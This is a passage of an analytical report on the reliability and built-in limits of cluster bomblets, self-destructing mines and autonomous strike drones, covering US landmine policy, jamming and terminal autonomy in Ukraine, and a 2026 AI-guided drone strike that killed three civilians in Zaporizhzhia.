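Far more of the duds in Kuwait were bomblets. CMS counted nearly 118,000 American dud bomblets in its sector. They included M77s, which the Army fired in rockets and which had only an impact fuze. The Army kept no record of how many failed in the war, so GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) used results from acceptance tests, in which the Army fires a sample from each production lot. In those tests, between 2% and 23% of the M77s failed to explode. A launcher fires 12 rockets with 644 bomblets each, so at those rates a full load would have left between 154 and 1,777 duds.

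The 23% failure rate comes from rockets cooled to −25°F (about −32°C). The Army had not retested those rockets at temperatures like the Gulf's, so 23% can't be taken as the failure rate in the desert. The Army had already withheld four other lots after failure rates of up to 25% at normal temperatures. For artillery bomblets, the tests suggested a failure rate of 2–3.3%.

Test staff found that about half the M77 duds they analysed had failed because an arming screw had not come loose. A ribbon has to shake the screw free while the bomblet tumbles, which it does for little more than a second before it starts to spin in the direction that tightens the screw. About a fifth of the duds had hit the ground at the wrong angle.

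Dud rates estimated in the field tend to be higher than those measured in acceptance tests. A Pentagon document cited in GAO's 2002 report puts the M77's dud rate in the war at 10–20%, and explosives specialists estimated 40% for Air Force bomblets in one area of soft sand. For cluster munitions in general, the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014) says that some manufacturers claim rates of 2–5%, while clearance specialists frequently report 10–30%.

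The Army paid little attention to duds while developing the rocket. It expected to use the weapon against a Soviet attack in Europe, where US troops would be defending and would not have to cross the target area. In the 1991 Gulf War, US troops advanced across target areas, and unexploded American bomblets killed at least 25 US military personnel.

### The M85 in Lebanon

An Israeli manufacturer designed the M85 bomblet to deal with such failures. It has an impact fuze and a self-destruct device in case the fuze fails. States that bought it commonly claimed a failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%. After Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, King, Dullum and Østern measured how they performed (*M85*, 2007).

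Israel had not released figures for the number of shells fired, so the researchers worked from the traces that strikes leave on the ground. A clearance team searched four of the six sites studied in detail, on and below the surface. Each shell holds 49 bomblets. At the three sites with enough evidence to calculate a failure rate, 11.5%, 12.2% and at least 9.6% of the bomblets had failed. The researchers could not calculate a rate for the other three sites but were confident it was well above 1%.

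Clearance teams heard only about places where people had found duds, so the sample leaves out any strike in which every bomblet exploded. This makes the failure rate look higher, but probably not by enough to explain the result. If 1% of bomblets fail independently, about 61% of shells leave no duds, and the other 39% leave 1.26 on average, or 2.6% of their bomblets. Looking only at sites with duds could make a true rate of 1% look like 2.6%, but not 10%. The bias would be larger if failures cluster in particular shells. At a site outside the detailed study, another clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of 1.5–3%, but it expected a full search to find more duds.

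Other choices lowered the estimate. The study counted only shells that had opened properly, which excluded 43 duds from three shells at one site. Conditions were also favourable, with professional gun crews, well-kept ammunition and mostly hard ground.

The self-destruct device failed so often partly because it shared causes of failure with the impact fuze. Both depend on a small slide moving into place to arm the bomblet. King and colleagues found duds with crushed fuzes, missing ribbons or damage from nearby explosions, which had interfered with arming before the slide moved, so neither mechanism could work. The M85 still failed less often than older American bomblets without self-destruction, but it was also better made, so they could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the device. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel also produced a version without the device. Clearance teams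 called both versions M85, so the researchers photographed the bomblets to make sure they were counting the ones with the device.

### Why tests and field counts differ

Bomblets usually do well in tests because testers fire them onto hard ground, which sets off the impact fuze. This leaves the self-destruct device largely untested. If the impact fuze works 98% of the time, firing 5,000 bomblets tests the self-destruct device only about 100 times. On soft or overgrown ground the impact fuze fails more often, so many more bomblets depend on the self-destruct device. An M85 bomblet needs spin to arm, but a larger propellant charge, which spins the shell faster, tends to produce more duds.

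Ground conditions affect mines differently. Mines can break apart on concrete, and on uneven terrain 5–15% of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. The RAAM does not arm unless it stops moving within 30 seconds of landing. Wind can later bury mines in sand or uncover them again, as US Marines found in Kuwait.

Storage and age affect both weapons. The 2002 US paper puts the shelf life of many mines at about 30 years, so tests on newer mines may be a poor guide to the reliability of mines that aircraft drop decades later. In a December 2025 memorandum, the Department of War (2025) told the services to keep checking how reliably stored mines self-destruct and self-deactivate.

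Field counts have their own errors. Searchers miss buried duds, which lowers the count, and they go where people have reported duds, which raises it. They often have to guess how many munitions were fired. Testers usually know the exact total, but their result still depends on what they count as a failure. Some sources give the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which leaves out duds that had not armed. King and colleagues reject this distinction because, in sensitivity tests, forces similar to rough handling or transport could arm such duds and set them off. A mine with a dead battery is probably safer than these duds, but it still contains explosive.

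People on the ground can't tell the difference anyway. A US explosives specialist told GAO that teams wait 22 days before approaching Gators, the longest timer setting plus 50%, and then normally blow them up from a distance. Robin (2020), in *it doesn't matter whether mines last weeks or decades?*, a discussion on a deminers' mailing list, still thought every deminer would prefer mines with these mechanisms, even if they sometimes fail. That seems right, because a mechanism that fails 5% of the time still removes 95% of the mines.

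### Mines near Shiraz in 2026

Recent field data are scarce. Norwegian People's Aid republished the 2007 study of the M85, with a *Notice of Re-Release*, after Lithuania gave notice in 2024 that it was leaving the treaty banning cluster munitions. The organisation rejects claims that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that even 1% would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, because armies fire so many bomblets.

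In March 2026, during the war with Iran, images appeared of what looked like Gator anti-tank mines in a village near Shiraz. CBS News said in *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* that it could not independently verify the images. But TWZ reported that the research group Bellingcat had worked out where some of them were taken, and an analyst writing on the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) identified one mine as a Gator from an air-dropped cluster bomb. Iranian state media said that several people had died and that some mines had exploded when people handled them.

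The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the US was last known to have used such mines in a conflict during the Gulf War. A witness who went through the village with Iranian officials saw four mines. If they came from the stock that existed in 1990, they were at least 35 years old.

None of this gives a failure rate, because the reports don't include the number of mines dropped or their timer settings. The deaths don't show that self-destruction failed either, since a Gator can have a 15-day timer, and a mine that kills someone in the first two weeks may be working as designed. Live mines found near Shiraz from mid-April onwards would be better evidence, if the people who cleared them recorded whether each one had armed.

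## What military value is lost when mines expire?

Even a self-destruct timer that never fails reduces a minefield's military value, because mines that have destroyed themselves cannot stop an enemy who arrives later. How much value is lost depends on the minefield's purpose and how long the army needs it.

### What a minefield is for

Armies use mines mostly to control how an enemy moves. The US Department of the Army's manual *Mine/Countermine Operations* (1998) distinguishes protective minefields from tactical ones. Protective minefields lie close to a defended position and hinder the final assault on it. Tactical minefields lie farther out, and may break up an attacking formation, slow it where the defenders can shoot at it, turn it in a direction that suits them, or block its route.

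Engineers vary the density to get these effects. A scattered minefield meant to break up a formation has 0.4 to 0.5 mines per metre of front, which gives a vehicle driving blindly through it a 40–50% chance of setting one off. One meant to block a route has more than 1.1 mines per metre, which raises the chance to at least 85%. In both cases, defenders have to fire at the vehicles that stop. Engineers can leave a nuisance minefield, which is meant to delay and worry the enemy, unwatched.

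A minefield that slows tanks in front of anti-tank guns only has to work during the battle, and the defenders may want to counterattack across the same ground soon afterwards. An airfield or a depot may need protection for months. An army that lays a nuisance minefield doesn't know when the enemy will come, so a shorter life means more days on which the enemy can pass safely.

An expired minefield may still delay an enemy. The manual recommends phony minefields, where soldiers disturb the ground to make it look mined, because an enemy who has already lost vehicles to mines may stop and waste time clearing it. Ground where the mines have expired could work the same way, but self-destruction is loud, and an enemy who hears hundreds of explosions can probably guess that the mines have destroyed themselves.

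### A defence that outlasts its mines

US scatterable mines last 4 hours, 48 hours, 5 days or 15 days, depending on the system. Troops can set the Gator to any of these except 5 days. The factory sets the timers of artillery mines, so gunners can only choose between shells with 4-hour and 48-hour mines. To ensure that none is still active at the deadline, the mines start blowing themselves up after 80% of the set time. A commander who wants the full density throughout has to lay new mines by then:

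| Life of the mines | Self-destruction begins after | Layings needed for 1 day | For 10 days | For 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes | 8 | 75 | 2,738 |
| 48 hours | 38 hours 24 minutes | 1 | 7 | 229 |
| 5 days | 4 days | 1 | 3 | 92 |
| 15 days | 12 days | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| Persistent | Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose gunners must turn an attack with a minefield 400 metres wide and 400 metres deep. At the manual's density this takes 320 anti-tank mines, and each shell holds nine, so they must fire at least 36 shells. If the attack may come at any time in the next 24 hours and they have only 4-hour mines, they must lay the field eight times, using 288 shells. That is the usual supply for 12 howitzers, which could otherwise be firing at the enemy. With 48-hour mines, 36 shells would be enough, but units normally draw 48-hour mines from a supply point for each mission.

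The commander can save shells by letting the field thin out. If the mines explode at an even rate over the last fifth of their life, half are gone once 90% of that life has passed. A field that began with 1.1 mines per metre then has 0.55, and a vehicle's chance of setting one off has fallen from about 85% to 50–60%. The field can no longer block the route, though it may still slow an attack.

Re-laying mines also takes staff work. Officers must warn neighbouring units before each laying and again an hour before the mines begin to self-destruct, so eight layings require 16 rounds of warnings.

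The manual links how long mines last to the rank of the officer who may approve them. A corps commander may delegate authority over mines fired from guns or ground launchers only as far as a brigade if they last more than 48 hours, but as far as a battalion-sized task force if they don't. This leaves the decision to mine ground for a long time to more senior officers, but a task force with enough shells could keep the same ground mined for a week by laying 48-hour mines five times.

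Troops using the Modular Pack Mine System, a portable American dispenser, can extend the life of mines already on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists a four-hour life for these mines, with up to three restarts. If each restart has to come before self-destruction begins, the mines can last at most about 13½ hours. After that, the commander must lay new mines or do without.

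### Korea and long borders

Persistent mines make most sense where an army expects an attack but doesn't know which year it will come. To keep one kilometre of border at blocking density for a year, the army would need either 1,100 persistent mines or 34,100 fifteen-day mines, along with the aircraft or trucks to lay a fresh set 31 times.

The usual example is Korea. *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a National Research Council study commissioned by the Pentagon, describes the case US commanders made for mines there. They expected a much larger army to invade with very little warning. Seoul was only 50 miles from the border, by the study's figure, and mines can be effective at slowing an advance through mountains. John Tilelli, who then commanded US forces in Korea, told Congress that mines were "absolutely vital".

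This argument depends largely on the short warning. With two days' notice, the defenders could scatter short-lived mines across the valleys, although they would need the same guns and aircraft for all their other tasks. With an hour's notice, they would have little besides the mines already in the ground. But the United States no longer controls those mines. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, it has handed those in the demilitarised zone to South Korean forces.

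A minefield can also last for years without each mine having permanent authority to explode. The National Research Council examined a planned replacement for the persistent mines in Korea, in which sensors would detect an intruder and a soldier would decide whether to set off the munition. The council judged that this system could match or outperform the old mines by 2006. The Pentagon had not decided whether to add a "battlefield override switch" that would let the munitions explode without a soldier's decision. Turning it on would delegate authority to use force across the whole field, instead of leaving a soldier to decide about each intruder.

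The committee thought the switch would make the system more flexible. But it thought that even without the switch, the system would have significant tactical advantages over the old mines and endanger fewer friendly troops and civilians. The committee had no time for independent modelling or simulation and admitted that its scoring was subjective.

### Casualties from an army's own mines

The same committee concluded that self-destruction gives commanders more freedom to manoeuvre and leaves fewer explosives behind. Its historical chapter gives examples of mines hindering the army that laid them. Traditional minefields sometimes did this in the fast-moving Arab-Israeli war of 1973. In Vietnam, US troops mined the edges of their base camps, then had to clear those mines or fence them off when the camps grew.

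Worse cases appear in 15 volumes on mine warfare that a US Army engineering agency compiled in 1972, which Human Rights Watch's *In Its Own Words* (1997) quotes at length. An engineer officer who served in Korea wrote that the Eighth Army had shipped 120,000 mines to its units and could account for only 20,000. UN troops who had retreated in the winter of 1950–51 ran into their own minefields when they advanced again in the spring. In one incident a man set off a mine, others ran to help and set off more, and within minutes 16 men were dead or wounded. A 1950 field manual had advised against nuisance minefields unless the army was abandoning the ground or the unit could bear the casualties it would take on returning.

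Enemies also dug up mines and used them again. In Phuoc Tuy province in Vietnam, they lifted 10,000 of the 30,000 mines in one barrier and later used them against the Australian troops who had laid it.

A 15-day timer would have removed most of the danger to troops who came back months later. In Phuoc Tuy it would have given the enemy only two weeks to lift the mines. It would not have stopped the enemy from using mines captured in storage, because the timers on those mines would not have started.

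Some of Human Rights Watch's conclusions go further than the records support. It argues that American mines caused most of the US mine casualties in Vietnam. Its main evidence is a 1969 Marine order stating that 90% of the components in enemy mines and booby traps came from the United States. But according to the same order, the enemy made most of these devices locally from American duds and refuse, so timers on mines would have prevented only some of them. Human Rights Watch attributes 33% of US casualties in Vietnam to landmines, while a study cited by the National Research Council attributes 11–15% to mines and booby traps.

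Timers on mines don't protect an army that advances sooner than it planned. On 28 February 1991, a US corps in the Gulf warned its soldiers that they were advancing so fast they might enter Gator minefields that were still active.

### The case against all antipersonnel mines

Until its timer runs out, a mine can kill civilians as well as soldiers. In a 1996 study quoted by Human Rights Watch, military experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross expected widespread civilian casualties in the first days after a large strike with scattered mines, because nobody marks these minefields and vegetation hides the mines. A 15-day timer does not protect a farmer who walks into one on the second day. Some timers also fail, as the counts in Kuwait suggest.

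The experts also doubted that the mines were worth the harm. They studied 26 conflicts and found none in which antipersonnel mines played a major role in the outcome. That is a demanding test, since a minefield can save a company of soldiers without affecting who wins the war. But the experts were experienced combat veterans, and others agreed. In 1996, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, publicly called a ban "militarily responsible".

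Serving commanders disagreed. Wesley Clark, then head of US forces in Europe, told Congress in 1998 that field commanders counted on self-destructing mines to protect their troops. One reason is that antipersonnel mines stop soldiers on foot from clearing nearby anti-tank mines. The National Research Council found that changes in tactics could not replace antipersonnel mines by 2006 without significantly more troops. It also warned that some alternatives might be less humane, since bombs and other air-dropped munitions also leave duds.

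The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits all antipersonnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The negotiators refused to make an exception for self-destructing mines because they still fitted the definition. Only the United States and a few western European countries had many of them, and other states might have demanded exceptions for their own weapons. The treaty still allows anti-tank mines and command-detonated devices, which a soldier sets off.

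### US policy from 2004 to 2025

President Clinton did not sign the treaty but said that the United States would sign it by 2006 if it had found and fielded suitable alternatives. In 2004 the Bush administration abandoned that goal. It decided to give up persistent mines of every kind after 2010 and to keep non-persistent ones for use anywhere. No later policy has brought persistent mines back. Later reversals have concerned whether US forces may use non-persistent antipersonnel mines outside Korea.

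In June 2014 the Obama administration announced it would stop producing and acquiring antipersonnel mines, as Just Security reported, and that September it limited their use to Korea. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), issued under President Trump, removed the geographic limit. It required every mine to self-destruct within 30 days, and some within two hours or 48 hours. It also let combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in each region, approve the use of these mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances and inform the defence secretary afterwards.

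In June 2022 President Biden restored the Korea limit and ruled out exports except for mine clearance or destruction. But in late 2024 his administration agreed twice within 12 days to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, according to the Stimson Center. According to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that opposes landmines, supporters argued that self-destruction made these mines safer. Ukraine was a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids antipersonnel mines whether or not they expire.

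On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that brought back most of the 2020 policy, much of it word for word. The Department of War again has no geographic limits on its use of mines, and combatant commanders again approve that use. The memo keeps the ban on persistent mines and the 30-day limit, but drops the sentence about two-hour and 48-hour mines. The 2020 policy had called for the disposal of persistent mines left in inactive stockpiles. Under the new memo the services may dispose only of mines that are inoperable or unsafe, although another clause limits stocks of persistent mines to the minimum needed for training. The two clauses seem to conflict when a persistent mine is in good condition.

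Both policies also allow the services to buy systems that troops can switch on and off remotely. Such a system could respond to a recall signal if the signal reached it.

According to *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald, Trump had also rescinded the US programme that helps other countries clear mines. This looks like a misreading, because the programme's name is part of the title of the Biden directive that Trump rescinded, and Hegseth tells officials to consult the State Department about the president's intentions for the programme.

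Hegseth gave officials 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to recommend a new policy. They may have done so in private, but no new policy appears to be public, and FCNL still describes the December memo as current. The interim rules require every mine used under them to expire within 30 days, but the rules have no expiry date and stay in force until the secretary signs a replacement. If the mines photographed near Shiraz in March 2026 were American, a combatant commander could have approved their use under these rules and told Hegseth later.

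### Treaty withdrawals and automatic mine-laying

Several of Russia's neighbours have also decided that they need antipersonnel mines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow early in 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines. The treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either.

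The withdrawing countries could still choose mines that expire, but the geography favours persistent ones. Finland's border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Keeping a tenth of it at blocking density for a year would take about 143,000 persistent mines or 4.4 million fifteen-day ones. A country that waits for clear signs of an attack before laying mines could use far fewer, but it would depend on its intelligence services for enough warning.

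Automation could make re-laying easier. The US Army's truck-mountable Volcano dispenser scatters up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that soldiers in Michigan fired a driverless version remotely for the first time in May 2026, and that it later laid two minefields without human assistance. With such trucks, an army could renew short-lived minefields without sending a crew out under fire. But commanders would then have one less reason to ask whether a field is still needed, because renewing it would no longer put a crew in danger.

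### Persistence, density and covering fire

Hegseth's memo describes mines as a "force multiplier" but gives no data. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which opposes the policy, told the Post that the United States faces no threat for which landmines are "on balance useful", and the article quotes no data from him either. Public evidence on how the length of time a mine stays active affects battles is limited, and wars are hard to compare.

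Until its timer runs out, a mine with a timer stops a tank as well as one without. A shorter life therefore matters only if the enemy arrives after the mines have expired, or if the cost of re-laying them forces the defender to use fewer mines.

Iraq's defence of Kuwait shows that long-lived mines may achieve little alone. Iraqi troops had months to lay extensive traditional minefields. The National Research Council recounts that coalition forces eliminated the fire covering these fields, studied them for weak points and then crossed them with hardly any delay. It says this was partly because the Iraqis couldn't watch and defend their barriers. But the coalition also controlled the air, so the case doesn't show what the same mines would have done in a more even fight.

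In Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive, by contrast, Ukrainian brigades with Western tanks attacked in the south and got stuck in minefields several hundred metres deep in places. Russian artillery, helicopters and drones hit the vehicles that stopped, and Russian forces scattered fresh mines into lanes that Ukrainian engineers had cleared. By autumn the Ukrainians had advanced only a few miles on the main axis.

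Long-lasting mines clearly helped Russia prepare. It spent at least half a year building these defences, and keeping the ground mined for that long with 15-day mines would have taken 16 layings. But everyone expected the offensive, so Russia might have managed with fewer layings shortly before it began. Once the tanks arrived, the age of the mines hardly mattered. The minefields were dense, deep and covered by Russian fire, and some of the mines that Russian forces scattered during the battle were types with self-destruct timers. The offensive also doesn't show how much antipersonnel mines added, because anti-tank mines stopped most of the vehicles, while antipersonnel mines mainly endangered the engineers clearing the minefields.

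## What has jamming in Ukraine done to limits on strike drones?

Jamming in Ukraine routinely cuts the recall signal to strike drones. Most strike drones at the front are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block drone links within 200–300 metres, and use larger jammers to cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones as well, and an FPV drone that loses contact with its pilot is usually wasted.

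To counter jamming, engineers on both sides have worked on onboard software that can finish the attack without the pilot, and on cables that replace the radio. Only the cable lets the pilot keep the chance to call off the attack.

### Completing an attack after the link fails

With terminal autonomy, the pilot still flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and marks it. Onboard software then follows the target from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. The pilot can usually make small corrections while the link lasts. If the link fails, the software continues to the point of impact. A jammer that covers only the last 300 metres is of little use, because the pilot marks the target from farther away.

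The link can also fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained that the Hornet strike drone can lose its satellite connection in a steep dive, and that its software then completes the attack (cited in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, a Ukrainian news report, 2026).

The software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, an article on Bondar's research. The table shows how long various distances take at an assumed speed of 100 km/h:

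| Distance flown without a pilot | Where the distance comes from | Longest time without recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Shortest final approach in Bondar's account | 4 seconds |
| 500 m | Minimum in a Ukrainian test in 2026 | 18 seconds |
| 1 km | Longest final approach in Bondar's account | 36 seconds |
| 3 km | Limit claimed by ZIR System, a Ukrainian manufacturer | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| 80 km | Reported range of a Russian drone that chooses its own targets | 48 minutes |

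The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the 80-kilometre drone, which is apparently the V2U. It reportedly navigates visually by the terrain, then detects and selects a target without human approval for the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in tests in May 2025. They also seem to have carried mobile-phone modems, so a recall signal might have reached some of them where there was coverage.

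An order has little time to become outdated during a final approach. Suppose events that would make a commander cancel an attack occur at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of such an event is about 0.05% during an 18-second approach and about 8% during a 48-minute flight. But in 18 seconds a pedestrian at the target can walk 25 metres, or a soldier can put up his hands, and only a pilot with a working link could respond.

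### What the hit rates rest on

Bondar estimated that the software raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% under remote control to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs an average of five to ten drones per hit without the software and one or two with it.

The estimate comes from interviews, not a published count of flights. CSIS reports that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, and some of those companies sell guidance systems. The report describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but its own ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. It also puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots without the software at 30–50%, so they would gain much less than beginners.

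The figures also depend on which flights people count. If a company leaves out drones that crashed before the pilot could mark a target, its hit rate will be well above the share of all launched drones that hit something. The standard for a hit is also loose. The drone has to come within a "reasonable radius", which probably means hitting a tank somewhere, but not necessarily where its armour is thin.

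Software can steer better than a pilot even over a perfect link, which accounts for some of the improvement. Pilots may see the video two or three seconds late, and they make mistakes when tired or frightened. A drone could therefore use the software and still obey an order to break off as long as the link works. An army gives up recall only for attacks that continue after the link has failed.

Soldiers were less impressed than the interviewees. A pilot named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the targeting software was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly (*Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*). Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. He found it most useful against targets that were already on fire. The Institute for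 the Study of War describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The operator had authorised an attack on one object and the drone attacked another, so the limit on what it could attack failed as well as the weapon.

Manufacturers explain the poor results differently. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the guidance company Twist Robotics, said that Ukrainian units began using such drones on a large scale in March 2024 but had lost interest by June because another company had sold them cheap kits without training. He may well be right, but he sells a competing product.

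By 2026 the systems had improved, at least on a test range. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial of seven companies' systems against a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked on from at least 500 metres away and had to hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting it in at least two of three attempts.

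If a system hits with probability *p*, it passes this test with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At a hit rate of 15%, the chance of passing is 6%, so six passes out of seven would be practically impossible. At 75%, the chance is 84%, or about six passes out of seven on average. The result fits Bondar's estimate, but with so few attempts it would not be very surprising at a hit rate of 60% either. The ministry's description mentions no jamming, woodland or decoys. The companies also had good reason to send their best equipment, because passing earned a recommendation for procurement.

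The ministry adds that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. It does not give the number of strikes or misses, so the increase may only mean that units launched ten times as many drones. In May 2026, Kramer's *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile of the defence minister, still described AI in Ukrainian weapons as in its infancy.

Some units have changed their minds. In March 2026, soldiers from the Khartiia brigade, to which the sceptical Volkov belonged, said they were using the Bumblebee, a drone that can identify and attack a target and works with or without a pilot. This comes from the introduction to LB.ua's interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026). The interviewee is the communications director of The Fourth Law, a company that makes guidance modules and would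 lose business if governments stopped the development.

### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so radio jamming does not affect them, and the pilot can turn the drone away until just before impact. Russia began using these drones in 2024. Euromaidan Press reports that they helped Russia retake most of the land that Ukraine had captured in its Kursk region.

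Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, said that fibre optics had proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting". In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that both armies had shifted their effort to cable-guided drones after running into trouble with image recognition. So for a time, the method that worked better under jamming, cable guidance, also kept recall possible.

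The cable connects only the drone and its pilot, so in the opening case headquarters would still have had to tell the pilot about the ceasefire, perhaps by telephone. A pilot who had not heard would have attacked the tank, as the munition did. But reaching a pilot behind friendly lines is much easier than reaching a drone in a jammed sector.

Cables have drawbacks that software does not. A cabled drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, the cable can snag or break, and each drone needs its own pilot for the whole flight. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told reporters that autonomy matters partly because it lets one operator control more drones. An army short of soldiers therefore has a reason to give up recall even where a cable would work.

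Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian volunteer organisation Dignitas, said that AI targeting works best 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed targets such as radars, and that soldiers generally avoid using it at the front. One reason is the danger of hitting their own side. This amounts to an informal geographic limit on the software, which protects the attacker's troops but not the many civilians who live 40 kilometres behind a front line.

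### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station.

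The New York Times published the fullest account in August, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Kramer identifies the drone as a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed it to fly to that petrol station and, once close, to choose the exact target itself, "most likely propane tanks", which its software had learned to recognise.

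The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned that they might evade ordinary drone detectors, presumably because many detectors work by picking up radio signals. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the drones had been aimed at military recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. Nobody outside Russia seems to know why the testers chose these targets.

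Bondar said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed. If Russia was already launching dozens of self-targeting drones a day in May 2025, as the Institute for the Study of War reported, it would be a little surprising for none to have killed a civilian until more than a year later.

### What investigators found and what they inferred

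Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. Some of the drones had landed without exploding, so much of their equipment was intact. The evidence supports some of the conclusions better than others:

| What investigators found | What they concluded | How firmly it follows |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group | No pilot was steering the drones | Firmly, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates would look the same |
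| Minicomputers made by Nvidia | Software on board chose the targets | Weakly, because the same computer can do many other jobs |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drones navigated by landmarks | Firmly |
| Code that listed types of target, including propane tanks | The drones could recognise and attack those types | Firmly, if the officials have described the code correctly |

New York Times reporters saw the debris of two unexploded drones and photographed the computers inside. Nvidia identified the computers as its own from the photographs. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but their account is specific and the hardware fits it. Meduza notes that before 6 July Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna.

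The evidence may not come from the drone that killed the three people. Kramer writes that the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was unencrypted and that officials could read it. But Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report based on the same investigation, says the data came from drones that had not exploded. The drone that hit the wall did explode, and the New York Times article does not show its wreckage. Most likely the investigators read the memory of similar drones and assumed this one carried the same software, which is reasonable for drones of the same model in the same series of attacks.

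It's also unclear whether the drone had chosen a target when it crashed. If it was still on its way to the station, the navigation software failed to avoid a building, and the target-selection software may have played no part in the deaths. This evidence doesn't support headlines about a machine that decided to kill three people. The people who sent an armed aircraft into a city with nobody able to stop it are responsible in either case.

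The investigators were lucky that Russia had left the memory unencrypted. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it from a captured drone. Encryption also hides the drone's limits, so after a strike, outsiders might never learn where the drone was supposed to go or what it was allowed to attack.

### Which limits the drone had

According to the Ukrainian account, the drone was limited to one place, the petrol station, and probably to one class of target, propane tanks. Its authority also ended when its battery ran out, though nobody has reported a separate timer. It had no antenna, so it could not have received a recall signal even without jamming.

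If these limits had worked perfectly, the drone would have found the fuel station, recognised a propane tank and flown into it, perhaps killing more people than the crash did. A geofence around the station would have allowed this, and a more accurate recogniser would have made it more likely. Built-in limits enforce the choices of whoever sets them, and here someone had chosen a civilian site as the target.

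Nothing suggests that the order was out of date or that the people who launched the drone changed their minds during the flight, so an expiry time or a recall signal would probably have gone unused. A pilot watching the video might have seen the wall or the people near it, but a pilot who had agreed to attack a petrol station would not necessarily have turned the drone away. Thousands of Ukrainian civilians have also died in other kinds of Russian air attack.

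A target list containing only military vehicles would have ruled out the propane tanks. It might not have prevented the deaths, because it would restrict only what the drone may choose to hit and not what it hits by accident. To cover accidents, the designers would need a condition on the warhead, such as arming it only after the software has recognised a permitted target, although a crash can still set off explosives.

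Kramer reports that some experts argue armies should be required to put such software into weapons, because an artillery shell or an unguided bomb falls on whatever is there. The argument has some force for a drone that would otherwise fly to fixed coordinates, since software that looks for a propane tank may at least prevent a strike if it doesn't find one. It has less force if a pilot could control the drone by cable instead.

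### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

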